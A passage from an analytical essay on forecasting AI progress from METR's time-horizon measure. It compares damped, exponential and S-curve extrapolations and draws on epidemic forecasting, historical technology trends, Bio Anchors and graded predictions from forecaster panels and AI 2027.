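Some of this shared error barely affects the trend. But if METR's 10-hour tasks happen to be unusually hard for their length, progress will seem to slow when models reach them. Testing more models won't correct this, so METR would need more tasks of that length.

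Even perfect measurements might not reveal the ceiling of an S-curve. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) point out that three noise-free observations determine a logistic curve, but only if the forecaster knows the curve is logistic. The growth rate of a logistic curve falls linearly as the level rises, reaching zero at the ceiling. Other S-curves slow down differently. One of their examples grows exactly exponentially until it is halfway to the ceiling, so no amount of data from before that point could distinguish a ceiling of 100 hours from one of 10,000. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to such data will still get a ceiling, with what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty".

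Economists distinguish statistical imprecision, which shrinks as observations accumulate, from identification problems, which remain however many observations there are (Manski 2026, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*). Random error in a horizon is imprecision, while the ceiling is an identification problem as long as all the data come from the part of the curve before the slowdown.

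For the same reason, the date when a superexponential curve becomes infinite is about as hard to estimate as a ceiling.

### The same problem in epidemics

Epidemiologists struggle to predict turning points in epidemics, even though they have better data than AI forecasters. They get new case counts every day, understand roughly why infections spread, and know that the size of the population limits how many people can be infected.

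*The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model of COVID-19 to Spain's cases up to 29 March 2020. In the model, people enter confinement at rate q and leave it at rate p, and each case would infect R₀ others if nobody were confined. In the long run, infections decline if R₀ × p/(p + q) is below 1. Otherwise they keep growing, more slowly than before, until the virus runs out of people to infect.

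The model fitted the past well, but its 95% interval for the forecast ranged from an epidemic that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. The model gave a 26% chance that confinement would bring infections under control.

Infections peaked around 18 April. Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, the day after the data ended, and the forecast applied to the earlier measures, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong.

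Castro and colleagues then generated complete, noise-free data from their own model, using parameter values for which confinement never stops the growth. Their preprint, *Predictability* (2020), reports that fitting the model to these data still gave a 3% chance that confinement would stop the growth. Even with the right model, the growth phase was compatible with a wide range of outcomes.

Their warning about bending curves is the one most relevant to AI. New infections slow during confinement whether the epidemic is about to peak or only settling into slower exponential growth. Similarly, if METR's horizons fell below the trend, that alone wouldn't show that a ceiling was near. Growth could continue at a lower rate, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' compute model. A logistic curve cannot represent that outcome, because it always has a ceiling.

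Turning points are much easier to see afterwards. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that three turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak could be detected 10, 5 and 7 days after they happened. It fitted an S-curve to the second wave and estimated the final total for both waves at 223 cases using data up to 25 May, 271 using data up to 29 May and 249 using data up to 6 June. The first wave had already levelled off before infections rose again, so a plateau may not be final.

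Five to ten days provide five to ten daily observations. METR's 2024–2025 trend was based on seven frontier models, and at that pace five to ten observations would take one to two years. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that AI progress could pass an inflection point well before anyone could confirm it.

### Would the choice have worked earlier?

A forecaster can apply a rule chosen today to the data up to an earlier date and compare the forecast with what happened. For a forecast from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds and GPT-4's of about 4 minutes give a doubling time of about 216 days. This is a reconstruction, because METR hadn't invented the measure yet, but it uses no later results to set the rate.

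| Rule applied in March 2023 | Forecast for November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Damped, with φ = 0.9 per four months | 30 minutes |
| Constant doubling time | 95 minutes |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 220 minutes |

METR originally estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Correcting the penalty would lower that by at most about 20%, so all three forecasts were too low. The damped forecast was too low by a factor of about ten, and horizons passed the permanent ceiling it predicted, two and a quarter hours, in less than three years.

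The accelerating rule came closest, but a forecaster in 2023 would have had little reason to choose it, because the horizons up to then showed no clear acceleration. It also fails when run backwards. If the horizon reached 16 hours in May 2026, its last doubling took four months, and each earlier doubling took longer in the same proportion, the horizon would have been 2 seconds in early 2015, four years before GPT-2.

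Reducing the doubling time by 5% with each doubling gives early 2019, which is about right. But two constant rates with a break around 2023 or 2024 describe the same history, and only the 5% reduction makes the horizon infinite, in less than seven years.

A rule that did well from March 2023 may have done so by luck, because one starting date is only one trial. A forecaster should repeat the test from several dates and report all the results.

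Refitting a model at successive cut-off dates is especially useful for S-curves. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one tended to stay close to the date of the forecast, so each fit made it look as if growth was about to slow or had just begun to.

Ge and colleagues' single S-curve put the inflection point eight months before their paper appeared, which is the pattern Sandberg and colleagues warn about. The estimate could still be right. Fitting the same curve to the data available at the end of 2023 and again at the end of 2024 would help test it. If the inflection point moves later as data are added, the estimate depends more on the method than on AI progress.

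### Does a measured mechanism imply it?

Forecasters can sometimes use other evidence to supply information that the trend lacks. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* fitted S-curves to Brazil's 2015–2016 Zika outbreak. The estimate of the outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data reached slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers drop sharply from May, so the turning point had to come before then. Fixing its date made the estimate stabilize much sooner.

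The Zika study's estimate of the final size stabilised whichever date the researchers assumed. They tried 1 February, 1 March and 1 April 2016, and the estimate approached the correct final size only as the assumed date got closer to the real one. A stable estimate therefore did not show that the date was right.

Results like this fall between a finding and an assumption. They are conditional results, which follow from the data if certain premises hold, and they are only as strong as those premises. Dampening can be one of them. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of slower growth depends on three main premises:

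- Computing power will grow more slowly from about 2028. Forecasters can check this as spending figures come out.
- More training compute lengthens the time horizon by a known amount. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the amount separately from METR's trend, but from little data.
- AI systems will not speed up research on their own. This is an assumption, and METR's findings at Anthropic already count against it.

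Suppose someone considers these independent and gives them probabilities of 80%, 70% and 40%. The probability that all three hold is then about 22%. Growth could still slow for a different reason or by a different amount if any of them fails, so the remaining 78% is not the probability that growth won't slow.

The same model gives conditional support to an undamped forecast until the compute slowdown begins. The premise about AI research matters there too.

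Forecasts of acceleration rest on a plausible mechanism, but one of its inputs is missing. METR has roughly estimated the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but nobody has made a comparable measurement of how much harder each further doubling will be. Until somebody does, we can't tell from the mechanism whether progress will accelerate or slow down.

A φ set by hand has the weakest support of the three. McKenzie and Gardner's theory implies dampening if trends break at random, but the forecaster needs to know how often AI trends break, and seven years of data contain at most a few breaks.

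### The law of decreasing credibility

Forecasters need assumptions because data alone never imply a forecast. Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, writes this as assumptions + data → conclusions. With the data fixed, stronger assumptions give stronger but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

Manski calls an assumption nonrefutable if the available data are consistent with both it and a contradictory assumption. Someone can therefore hold it indefinitely and challenge others to disprove it. Both sides of the AI debate can do this, and the data don't determine which side must justify its assumption. Alexander asks people who predict a slowdown to justify its timing, and they could ask him to show that the rate will hold at a one-month horizon.

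When several models fit the data equally well, forecasters commonly choose the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. They might therefore prefer an exponential, which has only two parameters. Manski knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true.

Kwa and colleagues had a better reason to keep their curve simple, since a more complex one might have fit noise, but that doesn't show that the line stays straight either.

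Another option is to give each curve a probability and average the forecasts. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to a similar practice in surveys, where researchers put a prior on their assumptions about people who didn't respond. They argue that there is usually little credible basis for choosing the prior.

If we average Moss's linear and quadratic dates for a 125-year horizon, each shift of 10 percentage points in the weights moves the averaged date by about three months. These weights are also assumptions, though people who have to make a decision may still need them.

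Manski's alternative is to state several assumptions of different strength and show what follows from each. Starting from a 16-hour horizon, a forecaster could say the following about two years later:

| Assumption | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|
| AI models do not get worse | at least 16 hours |
| The doubling time averages between 89 and 207 days | about 180 to 4,700 hours |
| The doubling time stays at 207 days | about 180 hours |

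Almost everyone would accept the first row, but it gives very little information. The second excludes the views of anyone who expects growth to slow below the long-run rate or rise above the rate since 2024. The third gives a single number, and METR's own estimates since 2024 are already evidence against it.

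## How the choice of scale changes the shape of the curve

Forecasters who assume a constant doubling time are counting progress in doublings. If they counted it in hours, the same forecast would show progress speeding up every month. A forecaster who says that progress is slowing or accelerating therefore has to name the scale.

Suppose the capability of the best AI model, on Ho and colleagues' scale, rises by half a unit every year. Their formula converts capability into a time horizon, and their logistic curve converts capability into a score on any benchmark. This example uses an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3.

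| Year | Capability | Time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.6 minutes | 18% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 16 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.7 hours | 82% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 11 hours | 95% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 69 hours | 99% |

Capability rises steadily, the time horizon explodes and the benchmark score levels off, yet all three columns describe the same models.

In general, if x is progress on one scale and y = g(x) is progress on another, then

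y″ = g″(x) × (x′)² + g′(x) × x″

where x′ is the speed of progress on the first scale and x″ is its acceleration. If g is a rising straight line, g″ is zero and the two scales agree about whether progress is speeding up. If g curves, it adds some acceleration or deceleration of its own. For a time horizon h with natural logarithm x, the formula becomes

h″ = h × ((x′)² + x″)

Growth in hours can therefore keep speeding up while growth in the logarithm slows, as long as the slowdown is gentle.

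### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

In January 2026, METR used its enlarged task suite to estimate the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Its estimate for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 11 hours 59 minutes. On a scale of minutes, this one upgrade added 399, more than all earlier AI progress combined, but on a scale of doublings it added 1.2, compared with about 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The comparison in minutes is not a sign of a breakthrough, because any quantity that more than doubles gains more than its previous total.

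The two estimates are not quite comparable, because METR corrected its program between them, on 3 March 2026. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that the figure for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, which seems to be the uncorrected value. With that value, the gain is 550 minutes, or 1.4 doublings. If the correction instead lowered the Opus 4.5 figure by the full 20%, the gain is 463 minutes, or 1.5 doublings. The contrast between the two scales remains in both cases.

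People also use "accelerating" to mean two different things. A chart of time horizons in hours has curved upwards since 2019, as any exponential does. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up 1.9-fold is a stronger claim, because it concerns the slope of a capability index that had been rising roughly in a straight line. If the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with that index, the doubling time has nearly halved. According to Infobae, METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

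### Does capability have a natural scale?

Height is measured on an interval scale, meaning that equal differences stand for equal amounts. A child who goes from 100 to 110 centimetres has grown as much as one who goes from 150 to 160. Some critics argue that AI capability has no such scale, so we can't say whether it is growing steadily.

Equal gains in a benchmark score may not be equal gains in capability, since the last tenth of the questions may be much harder than the first. The ECI is meant to correct for difficulty, but the spacing of its scores depends on the logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently. Many overlapping benchmarks narrow the choice of curve, but only if they all follow the same curve apart from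 their difficulty and slope. Without that assumption, the scores mostly just rank the models.

The choice of scale can also matter for time horizons, even though hours are real units, because the time people need may itself grow exponentially with difficulty. If one programmer fixes a bug in 10 minutes and a colleague takes three hours, few people would call the first 18 times as capable. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the human time by the same factor, an AI that improves by equal steps at regular intervals will have a time horizon that grows exponentially. The exponential curve would then reflect how human time rises with difficulty as much as how AI improves.

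METR claims less for its measure than the chart's reputation suggests. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR in January 2026, said that the important results were the slope of the long-run trend and the date it gives for a one-month horizon, not the horizon of any particular model. He argued that the slope is robust because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Hours are also a more practical unit than test points because employers pay for labour by the hour.

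Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises almost in a straight line with capability as measured by the ECI. This suggests that the two measures track something in common, but it doesn't establish that equal steps on either scale are equal steps in capability.

The critics seem right about that, and it weakens sweeping claims about whether AI progress is speeding up. It matters less for a forecast of a specific event, such as an AI model having an even chance of completing a 167-hour task by 2028, because whether the event happens doesn't depend on the scale. But the forecaster still has to choose a scale before extending a line, and that choice can affect the forecast.

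Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial and that the sample of human testers is too small and biased. A computer scores every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes. Changing the y-axis would not fix any of these problems. If the horizon on messy real work is shorter only by a constant factor, the trend keeps its slope but reaches each level later. If the gap widens as tasks get longer, which is how Naam interprets workplace data from OpenAI and Google, the horizon on real work also grows more slowly.

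### When the tests change

A trend can bend because the tests changed. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, while its longer ones require many steps in a row. Suppose one AI completes each step correctly 95% of the time and a better one 99% of the time. They differ by 4 percentage points on a single step, but on a 50-step task where every step has to succeed, they score about 8% (0.95^50) and 61% (0.99^50).

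Long tasks therefore separate similar models more sharply. As models move from short tasks to long ones, steady improvement in each step could look like acceleration. The same could happen to the ECI, because many newer benchmarks test long chains of reasoning. Some of the 2024 speed-up in both measures might come from this shared change in the tests, in which case the two measures are not independent evidence.

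Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML, a benchmark that models take without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent training has not focused on that kind of test. Another possible explanation is that joining easy and hard parts can create a bend in the curve, and WeirdML, as a single benchmark, has no such join. Both explanations fit the result. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

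### An ability scale for METR's data

The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian took a more constructive approach in their October 2026 study of METR's chart. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. METR's usual method assumes that the logarithm of these odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f:

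log-odds of success = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is an AI model's ability, t is the human time for a task, and f converts that time into difficulty for an AI. The curve f can bend but never goes down. Both f and β are the same for every AI model.

A second version also allows some tasks, and some groups of related tasks, to be harder than others of the same length. It lets repeated attempts at the same task succeed or fail together, too. If attempts were independent, about 60% of sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%.

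On held-out tasks, both versions beat the straight line on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the straight line cuts across the nearly flat stretch of difficulty. For most individual AI models, the uncertainty was too large to tell the methods apart.

The y-axis could also show the ability α. Each extra unit of α multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, so equal steps have a clear meaning, although only for tasks like METR's. After rescaling, the abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996, a closer match than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved time horizons achieved. METR's chart may therefore show ability more accurately than it shows the task lengths on its axis, and its straight line suggests that ability has grown steadily.

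The horizon's growth beyond a day depends on f, and METR's older suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours with which to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks should stay on the straight line. Suppose an AI model has a 24-hour horizon, and ability keeps growing at the rate that has doubled the horizon every four months. If each doubling of task length keeps adding the same difficulty, the horizon will be 192 hours after a year. If each doubling beyond 24 hours adds twice as much difficulty, it will be about 68 hours, and if each adds half as much, 1,536 hours. Ability grows at the same rate in all three cases, but a forecaster looking only at the horizon would report steady growth in the first, dampening in the second and acceleration in the third.

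Lifland and titotal's dispute about very long tasks is partly about the shape of this curve. Lifland expects it to flatten, while titotal expects the reverse for language models. METR notes that the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder can move between 2028 and 2050 depending on how much harder or easier each doubling becomes.

Even the units become unclear when horizons are as long as three years. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who works for three years with regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works for that long entirely alone. METR's older tasks involve no back-and-forth with people, so results on them cannot distinguish between these interpretations.

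### How a ceiling can imitate dampening or hide it

On an ordinary benchmark, gains shrink as scores approach the ceiling, which looks like dampening. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Lee gives scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The gain fell from 2.3 points to 1.5. But about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't memorized the answer key can't score much above 93%, and guessing alone gets 25%.

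If we count 25% as zero and 93% as perfect, then convert the scores to log-odds, the two gains become 0.47 and 0.45, which are almost equal. The apparent slowdown therefore came mostly from the ceiling. But for scores close to the ceiling, the result is sensitive to small changes in where we assume the ceiling is, so this calculation cannot prove that progress was steady.

Near the top of METR's suite, the estimate becomes unstable rather than flattening in this way. A strong model's horizon lies close to the length of the longest tasks, so there are few failures beyond it to constrain the curve, and the estimate can vary widely. Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or to 20. The interval for that estimate, 5 to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. An interval that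 wide could hide a real slowdown or a real acceleration.

METR's January 2026 version of the suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or longer, up from 14. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measured human time for 29% of all tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Most of the tasks without a measured time are longer ones. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that if METR's estimates for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, the trend for 2025 will bend in the wrong direction.

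Measuring these times is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers could take weeks away from their jobs.

METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions gives an idea of how much these problems could matter. About 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. METR probably overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

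| Treatment of Opus 4.6's results | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR warns against relying on the noise-adjusted figures, which are themselves extrapolations. When it added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

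The result falls on private tasks mainly because they exclude five public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the suite's public tasks, and METR suspects that the fall reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

These changes matter for the shape of the curve because they affect the newest model most. Removing the public tasks moves most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10%, but it shrinks the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 from more than one doubling to less than one. METR says that reasonable alternatives mostly stay within its published intervals.

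METR has since extended the suite. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November 2026 update that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend and does not support dampening up to that task length.

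The human times for the new tasks are also a weak point. Newsroom America describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones. If those estimates were twice the true times, the horizon at the long end of the suite would be about one doubling too high. The update also includes tasks with no simple right answer, such as scoring philosophical arguments. Models did worse than people on these tasks, and a time horizon for checkable tasks does not cover them.

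### Dampening on a stated scale

The same damping parameter gives very different forecasts on different scales. Suppose the horizon has just doubled from 6 to 12 hours in one four-month period. A forecaster can damp either the number of hours added per period or the number of doublings per period.

| Growth measured in | φ | Horizon after two years | Permanent ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 1 | 48 hours | none |
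| Hours | 0.9 | about 37 hours | 66 hours |
| Doublings | 1 | 768 hours | none |
| Doublings | 0.9 | about 223 hours | 6,144 hours |

The forecast with damped doublings is more than four times as high as the one with undamped hours. Even with φ at 0.9, the number of hours the horizon gains per period keeps rising for six years. A reader could fairly call this forecast a slowdown in doublings or an acceleration in hours.

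The right scale depends on what the forecast is for. Someone who wants to know the longest software project an AI could complete needs the horizon itself. Someone interested in jobs may care more about the share of tasks that AI can do. Suppose the tasks in a job range from one minute to one working month and are spread evenly across the doublings in between. That range contains about 13.3 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon adds about 7.5 percentage points to the share of tasks within it. If the horizon in hours grows exponentially without damping, the share rises in a straight line until the horizon reaches one working month and the share reaches 100%.

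Kwa warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. Some work also needs a success rate of 98% or more before anyone would hand it to an AI, so the time horizon at 50% success can grow quickly without making much of that work automatable.

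The reason for dampening also has to apply to the chosen scale. Slower growth in computing power is a reason to dampen a forecast measured in doublings of the horizon, because it lowers the horizon's growth rate in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Running out of tasks to automate is a reason to dampen a forecast of the share of a job that AI can do, but not a reason to expect the horizon to grow more slowly.

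## How damped and undamped forecasts have performed

Some forecasters have damped trends that continued for decades, and others have extended trends that soon stopped. Most pre-2025 forecasts of AI progress now look too slow, but the best-known forecast of accelerating progress was too fast, at least for its first nine months.

### Solar power and birth rates

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists solar power among the cases where forecasters expected a slowdown too early. The energy researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted the solar projections from successive editions of the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* against the capacity actually added. The agency repeatedly projected that additions would level off almost at once, but they kept climbing.

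Alexander says annual solar additions grew at the same rate every year, which is a little too strong. In 2018 the world added about as much solar capacity as in 2017, after China cut its subsidies. Annual additions then more than tripled by 2023, so a forecast that they had levelled off in 2018 would soon have been wrong.

The agency would object that its main scenario is a conditional projection based on policies that governments have already adopted or announced. Governments kept adding policies, and panels kept getting cheaper as factories made more of them, so the scenario's assumptions were too conservative year after year. People who used the scenario as a forecast adopted a dampening that the agency had assumed.

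The United Nations' 2008 projections explicitly assumed that fertility in every country would eventually move towards 1.85 children per woman. South Korea's rate was then about 1.2, so the UN expected it to rise in the long run, although the 1.85 figure did not come from Korean data. The rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 and edged up to 0.75 in 2024.

However, Alexander restricts this example to countries where births were declining, and a country drops out of that group once its decline stops. Germany's fertility rate rose from 1.24 in 1994 to about 1.6 in 2016, so a forecaster who had expected the German decline to end would have done well for two decades.

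### Trends that did stop

Processor clock speeds are a clear case of an undamped forecast failing. Intel sold a 33 MHz chip in 1990 and a 3.06 GHz chip in late 2002, so speeds doubled about every 23 months. At that rate, chips would have reached roughly 115 GHz by late 2012, but fast desktop chips that year ran at about 4 GHz. The fastest today run at about 6 GHz.

Heat stopped clock speeds from rising at their earlier rate. For decades, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so engineers could run them faster without the chip getting much hotter. Then the voltage stopped falling. Patrick Gelsinger of Intel warned in 2001 that chips were on course to produce as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor, and in 2004 Intel cancelled its planned 4 GHz Pentium 4. Transistor counts kept doubling, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. Extending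 both trends from 2002 would have given a correct forecast for transistor counts but too high a forecast for clock speeds.

Growth in airspeed records stopped even more completely. A British Gloster Meteor flew at 975 km/h in 1945, and an American SR-71 flew at about 3,530 km/h in 1976. The record thus doubled every 16 or 17 years, and another 50 years at that rate would have taken it to about 29,000 km/h, faster than a satellite in low orbit. The 1976 record still stands, though it covers only crewed jets, and the rocket-powered X-15 flew twice as fast in 1967.

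Alexander's list, the "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", excludes by definition any forecaster who correctly predicted a slowdown. Sceptics collect examples of the opposite error, extending early growth too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls this the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after the idea of projecting a newborn's weight gain into adulthood. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he applies the term to a forecast that Anthropic will have $2 trillion in revenue in 2030. Neither collection shows how often dampening fails, because nobody counted the forecasts that came out right. Forecasting competitions avoid this problem by choosing the series before anyone makes forecasts, but they include nothing like AI capability.

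### The S-curve of February 2026

Ge and colleagues, who are first on Alexander's list, fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic debunked Ge and colleagues' paper by releasing new models on the day it appeared. Releasing a model doesn't by itself show that a curve is wrong, but METR later measured one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6.

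To compare the two, we need the height at which the single S-curve levels off. Ge and colleagues show it in a chart without stating a number, but the quality of their fit limits how high it can be. The mean squared error over 15 models is 27.37, so the squared errors add up to about 411, and no single miss can be larger than √411, or about 20 minutes. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point. The curve must therefore have been lower at the inflection point than GPT-5's horizon plus 20 minutes. Lee puts GPT-5's horizon at 3 hours, and a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so

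ceiling < 2 × (180 + 20) = 400 minutes, or 6 hours 40 minutes

The true ceiling was probably lower, because the 3-hour figure seems to come from METR's newer task suite, which gave recent models longer time horizons than the suite Ge and colleagues used.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, nearly twice the highest ceiling possible under the single S-curve. That estimate alone doesn't rule out the curve, because its interval starts at 5 hours. METR's estimate for the next big release, Claude Mythos Preview, was 16 hours or more, which is stronger evidence against the single S-curve and hard to reconcile with it.

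The exponential that Ge and colleagues criticised was also too low. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 and doubling every 207 days gives about 5 hours in February 2026 and about 6 hours in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The measured horizons were more than twice as long both times. So the early results are strong evidence against one damped curve, but they don't show that METR's long-run rate was right.

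Ge and colleagues' other model, with separate S-curves for base models and reasoning, is harder to test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, and Fithian notes that METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May. The model still implies a rough upper limit on the horizon. In June 2026 the reasoning curve was halfway to its ceiling and the base curve was more than halfway, so each could at most double after that, and the horizon could at most quadruple. The exponential from o3 gives about 7 hours for June, which makes the limit about 30 hours. GPT-6 Astra would exceed that limit if second-hand reports that it can complete tasks of a working week, or 40 hours, are correct.

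An accelerating forecast from the same spring remains untested. The blog post *Over eight months of progress in two* converted Mythos Preview's jump on the capability index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise the horizon from 12 hours to 87. METR's suite at the time could not distinguish 87 hours from 20. Marcus adds that 50% success is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%.

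### Why Bio Anchors came out late

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, published Bio Anchors, a forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person, would arrive in the 2050s. Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train AGI from biological comparisons, such as the computing capacity of a human brain. Cotra then estimated how fast the available computing power would grow and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and calculated when there would be enough.

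Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra closely predicted how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her big error was in how quickly algorithms would improve. The table converts each yearly rate into the time it takes to halve the computing power needed for a given result.

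| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Improvement per year | Computing power needed halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition, 2012–2019 | about 1.7× | 16 months |
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3× | about 32 months |
| Epoch AI's later estimate for frontier AI | 3.0× | about 8 months |

Cotra started from the rate in the first row and deliberately slowed it. She reasoned that algorithms would improve more slowly for a system nobody had built yet than for a narrow test like image recognition, which researchers could optimise for directly. This dampening was a judgment with a sensible argument behind it. On a log scale, it accounts for about three tenths of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0. The rest comes from relying on one old task, where researchers had already found the easy improvements, while algorithms for frontier AI had much more room to improve.

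According to Epoch AI, computing power for training grew 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, with a threefold annual gain from algorithms, effective compute would increase a billionfold in about nine years. With Cotra's 1.3-fold annual gain from algorithms, it would take more than 13 years. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had warned that such an elaborate model might depend on one or two rough guesses. According to Alexander, Nostalgebraist was right about that but focused on the wrong guess, the falling price of computing, and mentioned algorithms only as a second example.

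It is too early to say that Cotra's date was wrong, because AGI by Cotra's definition has not arrived. Alexander calls the date twenty years too late based on what forecasters expect now. Cotra moved the estimate to 2040 in 2022. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the method used the right factors but set one growth rate far too low.

### Panels of forecasters

Asking many people gives a fairer sample than picking famous forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the best benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The first column of scores leaves out OpenAI's o3, whose results came out during the survey.

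| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were very accurate on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Many forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores had argued from how hard the test looked and had not extrapolated from earlier scores. On SWE-bench, some forecasters expected scores to climb the steep part of an S-curve, but the scores rose less than they expected.

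The forecasters were less accurate on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. The survey's outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains only part of the error. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion, and tripling it, which was the high end of what respondents usually assumed, still gives $19.2 billion.

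The forecasters were volunteers whom the AI Digest recruited through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were already among the people most bullish on AI, which makes their error in forecasting revenue more striking.

People who expected such machines by 2030 predicted a year of benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them decades later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, so the results don't show which view is more likely to be right.

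Less enthusiastic panels have missed by more. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6%, and superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on other questions, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. One surprising event does not prove that the low probabilities were mistaken, but a forecaster who had given it 50% would deserve much more credit.

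### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* predicted accelerating progress and included numerical forecasts that could be checked. In early 2026, its own forecasters checked those for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantity, they compared the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

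Depending on the average used, progress was between about two thirds and more than four fifths of the predicted pace. The project prefers the lower figure, which comes from averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise dominate. That is a reasonable choice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also averages the individual predictions, which gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

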